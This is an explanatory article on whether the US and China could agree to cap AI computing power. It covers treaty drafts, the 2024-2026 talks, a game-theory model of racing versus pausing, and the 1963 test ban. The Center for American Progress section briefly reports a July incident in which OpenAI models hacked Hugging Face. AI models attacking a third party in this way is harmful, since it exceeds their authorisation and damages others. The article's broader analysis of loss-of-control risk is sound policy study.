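# How rival states come to accept limits on AI computing power after first refusing them

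## What a limit on AI computing power would restrict

A limit on AI computing power is an agreement between states to restrict the amount of hardware that runs AI, or to ban some uses of that hardware. Any such agreement would depend on the United States and China. Ninety percent of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI is in those two countries, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A mutual limit, one that binds both countries, would cover most of this computing power, but a limit on only one would mostly help the other.

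People who work on AI call computing power "compute". The word covers the specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the electricity they use and the amount of calculation they produce. Developers need compute to train a model, which means adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it performs well. They need more each time somebody uses the finished model, which is called inference. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts spending on compute by America's biggest technology companies in 2026 at about $670 billion, or roughly 2 percent of US GDP.

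### Why governments look at the chips

Supporters of a limit fear what AI training could lead to. Several companies aim to build superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at virtually all mental tasks, and many researchers doubt that anyone knows how to keep such a system under control. Supporters also worry about nearer-term dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and mass unemployment.

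A government that wants to slow AI development can control chips more easily than algorithms, which can be sent by email. Chips are physical objects, a top-end one cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, and the developers of leading models need thousands of them working together. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise begins its technical case with the premise that advanced AI requires compute and will depend on it more as systems gain wider abilities.

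Very few firms make AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the bottlenecks in the supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three companies dominate production of the specialised memory. China is developing its own supply chain, so production is slightly less concentrated than these figures suggest. Still, a government that wanted to count new chips would know which factories to monitor. Finished data centres are also hard to hide once they hold about 100,000 chips, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*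 proposes monitoring them by satellite.

### Counting in FLOP

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic by a computer. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second, and people often confuse this rate with the total.

Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

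Take 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025. Developers can train with shorter, 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the speed. No real system keeps its chips fully busy, so assume they do half of what they could. One day's work is then:

16 chips × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 2 × 0.5 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

At that pace, the sixteen chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Ten thousand of the same chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

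Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit the amount of calculation used in training instead, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). By the estimate they use, the calculation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year as algorithms improve. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 three years from now, so a fixed limit would allow steadily better systems. To keep the limit effective, negotiators have to lower it on a schedule or restrict research into algorithms as well.

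### Terms from arms control

Such an agreement would be a form of arms control. In 1961, the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. Two governments that expect the worst of each other can still both prefer a world with fewer missiles or smaller AI training runs.

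Rival states want verification because they expect the worst. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. States most want to detect breakout, a secret or sudden violation that aims at a decisive advantage. With AI, that would mean trying to build superintelligence before anyone else can intervene. Ratification is the domestic approval that makes a signed treaty binding. In the United States it requires two thirds of the Senate, so a president's signature alone is not enough.

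### Four kinds of limit

"Limiting compute" can mean at least four different things, and a government might swallow one of them while refusing the rest.

States could limit the number of FLOP used in any single training run. Owners would keep their chips and could still sell access to their existing models, but nobody could train a new model that exceeded the limit. A rack of chips doing permitted work looks much like one doing forbidden training, so enforcement requires monitoring what the chips are doing as well as counting them.

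A cap on chips limits how many H100-equivalents each state may run or how many factories may produce each year. It requires less intrusive inspection, since inspectors mainly count chips. But it is also less selective, because it restricts hospitals and banks that want to use AI as well as laboratories trying to build superintelligence.

Cutting the number of installed chips goes further, because owners would have to scrap hardware they have paid for. It also gives the most protection against breakout. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a country that later changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild. But they decided against this option so that people could keep using today's models.

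Finally, states could pause frontier research, the work of making the most advanced models more capable, while the number of chips keeps rising. Chipmakers and cloud companies would keep growing under such a deal, which should soften their opposition. But if the deal collapses, the race would resume with far more hardware than before.

### The MIRI draft treaty

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a halt to the race for superintelligence, published a draft by Scher and colleagues that mainly limits the computing power used in training runs. Anyone may train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10^24 the draft bans training, with exceptions for uses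 such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models.

Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. The limit is 16 because a person with that many unmonitored chips could reach the lower threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the forbidden one. Private companies would keep ownership of their chips. New chips would be monitored from the factory onward, and the draft would let the governing council cap yearly chip production.

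Besides the ceiling on computing power, MIRI's *Summary* lists restrictions on research into better algorithms and more efficient AI chips, sanctions on violators and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. A state that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it did not leave with the means to build superintelligence. The agreement might last decades.

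Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would mainly give up its lead. It would also face costs to industry and financial markets, and the risk that inspections leak secrets. They estimate that if America stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If they are right, the lead is worth less than it looks. China would give up its chance to overtake and would have to let American inspectors into its data centres. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of the whole council, which would begin with the United States and China as its only members, each with a veto. Washington could therefore block China's purchases of foreign chipmaking machinery. In return, China would get parity with the United States on the council, which it lacks in the technology itself.

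The paper describes its numbers as best guesses. The upper threshold is certainly low, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. The paper also acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and suggests building up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures and hotlines.

### Plan A

The other detailed proposal is a story, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a wise American government through the next decade and a half. The group recommends the plan but gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

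In the story, the United States and China strike their deal in 2029, after an election dominated by AI. *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, describes what follows. Both countries declare their compute, and the whole world stops training new models for a while. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that companies publish their methods. The two governments put all the chips they can find into data centres that the other side's auditors may enter. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives the authors' estimate that this covers about 98.5 percent of chips. The two states then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability together until 2035, when the best systems match top human experts, and pause at that level until about 2040.

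Compute keeps growing throughout the scenario. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, calculates from the scenario's figures that the world's stock rises about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, defends this growth. The co-authors want AI to keep improving enough to help with safety research, and they would rather that improvement came from chips, which inspectors can guard, than from algorithms, which leak to secret projects. Spare compute also lets developers choose safer methods that are less efficient.

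One drastic proposal for handling a collapse of the deal would have America build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where the other's forces could easily reach them. If the deal ended, the owners would destroy the sites before the rival could seize them, and each state would rely on a reserve of chips proportional to what it held before.

Under the deal, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80 percent to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 percent to 20 percent, according to figures Forethought cites. American companies also lose their trade secrets. China benefits from both changes, but it has to open its data centres to auditors and leave its newest ones exposed on America's border.

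Each state would also hold a switch that could cripple the other's economy, and the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of using it. In the scenario, the two governments disagree in 2031 over a new training method, and the president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi gives way. A reply from the team behind the plan was that even this is better than the status quo, and that the team would welcome a better design. The critic seems right that the lack of a procedure would make the plan harder to accept. Officials in both capitals would be trading a danger they find diffuse and uncertain for a concrete one.

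Some people who like the general idea would reverse it, restricting chips and letting software advance. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a staff member at Lightcone, which helped with the scenario, guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years on their own. Davidson also leans towards restricting chips, at least at first. States can build more chips later, but once they have built a data centre, it will be very hard to persuade anyone to demolish it.

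Actual diplomacy is far from either text. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi, the US and Chinese governments were considering a dialogue on AI risks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) urged them to limit it to a modest exchange of technical practice and avoid arms-control-style bargaining. As of December 2026, none of the four kinds of limit on AI compute is in force between the two countries.

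## Why Washington and Beijing have resisted, and when a mutual limit would pay

American and Chinese officials have been discussing the dangers of AI since 2024. So far they have agreed only to keep talking, to set up a channel for serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans in charge of major military decisions.

### The talks so far

The first official meeting on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed at a summit in San Francisco to hold a dialogue. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the conversation's drift away from AI risks and into politics and trade.

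In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The pledge did not restrict AI development. The Geneva dialogue never had a second round. A Chinese account, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), dates the standstill to the start of Donald Trump's second term in early 2025.

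MacCarthy and Schonander credit an American AI model with restarting the talks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that the company would not release it to the public. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the main American voice on the subject, said the two sides would work out best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. These practices would not limit either government's own AI programmes. Two months later, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments had still announced few details. Both governments also said they had agreed on "strategic stability" at the summit, but Liu (2026) compared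 their summaries in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it.

After Xi visited the White House on 24 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence is "super intelligence"), with the next meeting due by November. It also announced a communication channel for AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War's red telephone. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the deal doesn't restrain AI development and has no enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore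 classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals avoid accidents and misunderstandings, rather than as arms control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military action and that AI should never launch it alone (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi spoke more generally, asking the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (Xinhua, *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the military understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding concerns how armies use AI, so it doesn't limit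 what companies in either country may train.

In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What Washington objects to

Trump treats AI as a contest with one winner. In September he played down the need to slow development, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In May, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China and said that Washington could discuss guardrails because it was in the lead. In November he described that lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

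People disagree about how large this lead is. Bessent has said China is "substantially behind". The Fudan analysis cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that in March 2026 the best American model beat the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on Arena, a widely used benchmark. But American private investment in AI was about 23 times China's.

American officials also expect China to cheat or to carry on regardless. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September. Distrust over copying adds to this suspicion. A White House memo accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models, or train new models on the outputs of better ones. Although there is no AI arms-control agreement for distillation to violate, an official who believes that Chinese companies are already taking American technology in secret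 will not rely on their word that they have no hidden data centres.

In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His administration is less hostile to its own controls. In June it used export controls to force Anthropic's best models off the market for weeks, and it has built what Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls a "secret, de facto licensing system" for American models. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, takes this as a sign that the administration is willing to act. These actions are at least evidence that Trump objects to foreign limits on American AI more than to limits in general.

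China could address only one of these objections. If Beijing agreed to pause and let others verify it, "the Chinese won't pause" would no longer be true. The worry about the lead would remain, because an agreement would hold the leader back even if everyone complied.

### What Beijing objects to

Xi has publicly favoured cooperation on AI safety, so China's objections are mostly about the terms of that cooperation. Shortly before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV gave the clearest statement of these objections in a post that many observers read as China's conditions.

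CCTV's first condition was that the two sides must separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". Beijing might therefore discuss AI that could cause serious harm, but not slowing China down. China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and a freeze at today's levels would leave it short of that goal. The Fudan analysis criticizes debate in Washington for focusing on keeping American dominance and preventing China from catching up. Asia Times (2026) reports that many Chinese commentators are suspicious of the talks themselves, arguing that Trump's government asked for them because it fears that China is gaining the upper hand.

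The second condition was that America first prove its rules work on its own companies. CCTV singled out Anthropic and asked why Washington should not investigate such firms, publish their rules and submit them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict anything. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already partly met this demand. Several state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028.

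Export controls are Beijing's most concrete grievance. Since January 2026 American rules have let Nvidia sell its second-tier H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, if the US government receives a share of the revenue and the chips pass through the United States for testing. By the time of the May summit, Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Researchers at Fudan University say Beijing held back because it worries that somebody could tamper with the chips or install a backdoor during the tests, and because it does not want to recognise American authority over the supply chain. In November Bessent was still reporting a "paucity of orders". The controls give Washington something to bargain with, but they also lead Beijing to see any American rule about chips as a way to stay ahead. The MIRI draft treaty would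 make this grievance permanent by giving Washington a veto over China's purchases of chipmaking machinery.

None of the 2026 agreements involves inspection, so China's reaction to the chip tests is the closest guide to how it would receive foreign inspectors. Writers at Fudan University object that the testing is unilateral, and CCTV asked for outside audits of American firms. Both complaints would be weaker if inspection applied equally to both countries. But it is easy to demand access to another country's laboratories, and Beijing has not offered to open its own.

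### Modest talks or pacing

Two American proposals from the summer of 2026 took opposite lessons from all this.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a modest exchange in their commentary for the Brookings Institution. Each government would describe how it tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and unreliable code, and how it reduces them. Each would then adopt whatever it found useful, regardless of what the other did. They would exclude export controls and China's open models, which anyone can download. Beijing would see pressure on those models as an attempt to hold back its industry. Their example is the Lima pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Both presidents already wanted this for their own reasons, and their diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Such an agreement needs no inspectors, because neither side relies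 on the other to keep it.

A government that would cap its own computing power regardless of what its rival did doesn't need a treaty. If the United States and China accept caps, each will do so because the other does too.

The Center for American Progress wanted officials to raise that possibility in September, under the name "pacing the frontier". It proposed that the Americans open with a technical briefing on a July incident, in which OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and then ask directly whether China would consider ways to slow development. It listed five things the talks could produce: an emergency channel, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The summit produced the channel and a date for more talks but no shared definition, so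 the two governments may not agree on when to use the channel.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, stands between the two camps. He wants agreements that put "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints" on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal and judge it too ambitious. Beijing would probably object that the proposal is lopsided.

So far events favour the modest camp's predictions, since everything the two governments have agreed could fit into a Brookings-style dialogue. Such talks are useful even to hawks. At an Asia Society event that Chow covered, Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, said that talking is how Washington learns where Chinese AI is going. But the Center for American Progress makes a larger claim, that the two rivals can slow down without trusting each other, as long as both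 understand how bad a loss of control would be. Whether that is right depends on what each would do if the other slowed down.

### Two games

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose the United States and China can each either race or pause. This gives four possible outcomes, and how a state ranks them determines what kind of game it is in.

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each state most wants to race while its rival pauses. Its second choice is for both to pause, its third is for both to race, and its last is to pause alone. America therefore does better by racing whether China pauses or races. The same is true for China, so both race, although both would have preferred a mutual pause.

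A **stag hunt** is named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. Either can leave and catch a hare alone, but the other then gets nothing. Here each state most wants both to pause, and its second choice is to race while its rival pauses. Each side now does best by copying the other. Joint pausing and joint racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

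Bessent's remark that America cannot pause because China won't fits both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, since in both games a state races if its rival does. The games differ in what America would do if China stopped. Trump's claim that whoever wins with AI wins implies that America should race even then, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Critics of a moratorium usually assume this version. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That is also true in the stag hunt, so it doesn't settle whether America should cheat if China had stopped too.

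### When a pause becomes self-interested

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a model to work out which game the two states are in. They argue that this depends mainly on how bad a state thinks it would be to lose control of a superintelligence. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

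In the model, one of the two states eventually builds superintelligence, and there are three ways this can end for each of them:

- It wins safely, which is worth 1.
- Its rival wins safely, which is worth 1 − W. W is the size of the winner's advantage. If W = 1 the winner takes everything and the loser gets 0.
- The winner loses control of the system. This is a catastrophe for both states, worth −C to each.

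A state that pauses takes every precaution, and if it wins, it wins safely. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, and they acknowledge that such surveys are very uncertain. The model writes the chance of a safe win as *s*, so *s* is 1 for a pausing state and 0.85 for a racing one. A state's expected payoff is then:

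(chance that it wins) × [s − (1 − s)C] + (chance that the rival wins) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

where *s′* is the rival's level of safety.

Two equally capable states each have a 50 percent chance of winning if they make the same choice. A racer gains more by cutting corners when technological uncertainty (σ) is lower, because speed then brings victory more reliably. At σ = 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time.

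Take W = 1, so that losing the race is worth nothing. The table gives one state's expected payoff for two values of C.

| What the two states do | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |

In the second row, a state that races against a paused rival wins 82 percent of the time. With C = 1, each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.70 on average, so racing brings 0.82 × 0.70 = 0.57. That is more than the 0.50 from a joint pause, so the state would cheat on a rival that had stopped, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With C = 3, each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40, and racing brings 0.33. The state then prefers to keep the bargain, and the game is a stag hunt.

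The switch comes where the two payoffs are equal. Roussel and colleagues derive a general formula for it. A state should pause alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice) − 1

where *s* is the racing value, 0.85, and B = (1 − s)/σ, which here is 1.5. For two equal states this gives about 1.59. A second formula gives the point at which a state should pause even though its rival is racing, and this is much higher, at about 8.86.

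C measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than defeat by the rival, on a scale where defeat is zero and victory is W = 1. A leader with C = 0 thinks losing control of AI would be no worse than losing to the other side. At C = 1.59, going from defeat to catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as going from victory to defeat. Anyone who believes that catastrophe means human extinction should easily put C above 1.59. Someone who expects a bad but survivable accident, or who regards Chinese or American domination as a kind of death, may put it lower.

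Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is a race. Trust is the stag hunt, in which both states racing and both pausing are stable outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both states are frightened enough to pause whatever the other does. In Subversion, one state is well ahead and pauses, and the follower sees a chance and races.

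In the last case, suppose that the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice. The leader's cut-off for joining a pause falls almost to zero, while the follower's rises to about 3.1. At C = 3, where two equals could have struck a deal, the follower now races even if the leader stops, because a pause in this model keeps the leader's chance of winning at 80 percent and the follower's at 20. This matches Beijing's complaint that a pause would freeze it in second place. American officials fear the reverse, that their lead would disappear during a pause. The same agreement cannot both preserve the lead and erase it, so negotiators would have some room to design one that worries each side less.

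### How far to trust the result

The model shows that racing need not always be in a state's interest. It is less useful for measuring how close the world is to a moratorium, because modest changes in its inputs move the cut-off a long way. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the cut-off for two equal states drops from 1.59 to about 0.8. Doubling σ has a similar effect. If racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, the cut-off rises to about 2.9.

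A more serious problem is that the model assumes somebody still builds superintelligence, safely, after both states pause. This is why a joint pause between equals is worth as much as 0.50 to each. The MIRI draft, however, might forbid superintelligence for decades, and a leader who expected to be out of office or dead before any benefits arrived would value that less. If a joint pause were worth no more than losing the race safely, the cut-off would rise to about 5.7. But a long pause also spares each state the risk of defeat, which should be worth something. The cut-off for a lasting halt therefore probably lies between the headline figure and 5.7, which means leaders would have to be more afraid than the headline result suggests before a halt was worth accepting.

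Even above the cut-off, both states may go on racing. At C = 3, a state that expects its rival to race gets −0.03 by racing too and −0.19 by pausing alone, so racing is the better choice, although both would gain half a point by stopping together. The payoffs imply that at C = 2 a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 percent likely to pause. That threshold falls to 48 percent at C = 3 and 20 percent at C = 5. The Center for American Progress is therefore partly right. Greater fear reduces the trust that a deal requires, but it takes a lot of fear to remove the need for trust altogether.

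Verification can also make cheating less attractive. If a state cheats and its rival notices in time and starts racing again, the cheater gets the payoff for a joint race instead of the payoff for racing alone. In the C = 1 case, which was a prisoner's dilemma, a 24 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. For leaders with C = 0, who fear defeat as much as catastrophe, the chance must be 72 percent. These figures assume that the rival can respond quickly enough to cancel the cheater's whole advantage, which becomes harder to guarantee as the stock of chips grows.

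The main difficulty is that governments act on the risks they perceive. Roussel and colleagues treat C as a fact that both states know, and leave differing beliefs to future work. Suppose instead that Beijing puts C at 3 and Washington puts it at 1. Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, does best to race too. Both also race if each puts C at 3 but wrongly believes the other puts it at 1, so a government's alarm helps a deal only if the other government knows about it.

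A government that says it is alarmed about AI may not help much either, because every state in the table does better if its rival pauses, including a state that intends to race. Even a government with no fear of AI would have reason to give speeches about human control, in the hope that its rival would slow down. Promises on nuclear launches or military AI are weak evidence of alarm for the same reason, since neither government has to give up a capability it wants. Restrictions that a government puts on its own leading companies are stronger evidence, because they require a sacrifice.

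To show that fear is rising, Roussel and colleagues point to open letters by researchers, American polls, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence of rising fear in the American and Chinese governments. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office, and a government that founds an institute to test models may still be unwilling to stop building them. The paper also offers little evidence about China. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party has reason to worry, since a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. But the think tank guesses that the Party believes its own laboratories are under control, and that it sees the greater danger in an American company rushing out a new model under pressure from investors. A Chinese leader who thought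 that way would want only the American laboratories to stop.

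## How fear of catastrophe turns into support for limits, and when it does not

Roussel and colleagues treat a state's fear of catastrophe as a fixed number, but a frightening event can raise it within days. For an agreement to follow, people have to pay attention and roughly agree on what the danger is. A leader with the power to act then has to offer a specific remedy, and negotiators need a text that both sides can sign before the fear fades. In the Cold War, all these steps were completed in 1963, after nine years of failure.

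### Nine years of fallout

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, spread radioactive fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew later died of radiation poisoning. India's prime minister called for a test ban, and Americans wrote to the White House demanding a halt. But in the first poll after the accident, 71 percent of Americans supported going ahead with hydrogen bomb tests, according to *The Politics of Failure* (Graham 1989), an MIT thesis that draws on more than 500 opinion surveys.

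By 1957 a slim majority of Americans had come to think fallout was dangerous, but only 10 to 20 percent ever gave it as their reason for wanting nuclear tests to stop. Most people thought the harm would come in the future, and they did not trust the Soviet Union to stop testing if America did.

Graham found that public opinion was fairly stable if one separated two questions, although earlier scholars had concluded from the polls that it was volatile. When pollsters asked whether American tests should continue, an average of 60 percent said yes. When they asked about an agreement that would stop Soviet tests too, an average of 67 percent were in favour. Surveys in 1955 and 1956 put both questions to the same people. In these, 15 percent wanted the United States to stop its hydrogen bomb tests and 80 percent did not, but 62 percent of those who said no liked the idea of all countries, including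 Russia, signing an agreement to stop. Together with the 15 percent, this makes about 65 percent for a mutual ban.

In 1956, Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, proposed that the United States stop testing large hydrogen bombs, but he never made clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop as well. A one-sided halt was unpopular, and President Dwight Eisenhower, who had access to confidential polling, attacked the proposal as one-sided and won easily. Peace groups kept campaigning about fallout anyway, and Graham argues that they hid from politicians how much support a mutual ban already had.

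The United States and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. In 1961 the Soviet Union broke the moratorium and set off about 50 bombs in the atmosphere in 60 days. John F. Kennedy had entered office wanting a ban, but he resumed American tests underground within weeks of the first Soviet test and in the atmosphere the next spring. In a Minnesota poll, 89 percent of respondents approved of the decision to resume.

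### The missile crisis and the speech

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for two weeks the two countries were close to war. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at "between 1 in 3 and even". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) describes that danger as the catalyst for détente, the later easing of US-Soviet relations.

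After the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that "evil has brought some good", because people had now felt the threat of nuclear war more tangibly. Among other things, he proposed ending all nuclear tests. Kennedy's reply was lukewarm. In American University's *Norman Cousins*, historian Peter Kuznick credits Cousins, a magazine editor who also co-chaired the antinuclear group SANE, with breaking the impasse. At a White House meeting in November 1962, Cousins had offered to go and see Khrushchev, according to OpEdNews. He went to Moscow in December and again in April, and reported after the second trip that Khrushchev was frustrated. When Kennedy asked how to show he was sincere, Cousins suggested a speech and sent in a draft.

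Through Cousins, each leader learned that the other was alarmed too and wanted a way out.

In his speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude toward the Cold War. He also announced talks on a test ban and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. His speechwriters had worked without the State Department, the CIA or the military chiefs.

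The negotiators already had a text to work from. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had proposed a detailed draft of a partial test ban that was close to the final treaty. Because the draft allowed underground tests, it avoided the dispute over inspections. The talks in Moscow took only 12 days, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 5 August 1963.

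### Did the public change its mind?

The evidence that Kennedy greatly changed public opinion is thinner than JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* suggests when it says that he "convinced a fearful public and a divided Senate". His American University speech drew little attention at home. In the following week the White House received 896 letters about it, compared with more than 28,000 about a bill on freight prices, according to the encyclopedia article *American University speech*.

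A week before the Moscow talks, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) reported that 47 percent of Americans favoured a test-ban agreement outright. Another 26 percent favoured it on conditions, mostly that Russia keep its word or accept inspection. Nearly all of the 17 percent who were opposed expected Russia to break the agreement. Those polled also overwhelmingly approved of Kennedy's decision to resume testing in 1961.

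That is the same double attitude as in the 1950s. Gallup polls listed by the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, an arms-control group, also fit it.

| Date | What people supported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–56 | America stopping hydrogen bomb tests | 15% | Graham |
| 1955–56 | A ban that also binds Russia | 65% | Graham |
| April 1957 | America stopping if all other nations do | 64% | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |
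| April 1958 | America stopping, with no mention of others | 28% | Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers |
| July 1963 | A test ban agreement with Russia | 73% | Harris |
| July 1963 | America's decision to test after Russia did | 82% | Harris |

Graham finds little evidence that the Cuban missile crisis changed what Americans thought of a nuclear test ban. The crisis made them more afraid of war, and it pushed Kennedy and Khrushchev to negotiate, so it was mainly the government that changed its position. Kennedy had settled for a partial ban before learning how popular a mutual ban was, and some of his advisers believed he later regretted settling. But a private count of senators that spring had found that a complete ban was ten votes short, so better polling might not have been enough to secure one.

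Supporters of the treaty also organised. Cousins brought together about 30 groups, and by late spring they were finally stressing in their publicity that the ban would bind both sides. The Federation of American Scientists urged its members to write to and visit senators, and told them how to claim equal time on local radio. New polls put support for the treaty between 60 and more than 80 percent. Twenty-three senators had regularly opposed Kennedy on related issues, and if about a dozen more had joined them, they could have defeated the treaty. Graham argues that potential opponents concluded from these polls that they would gain nothing by fighting it.

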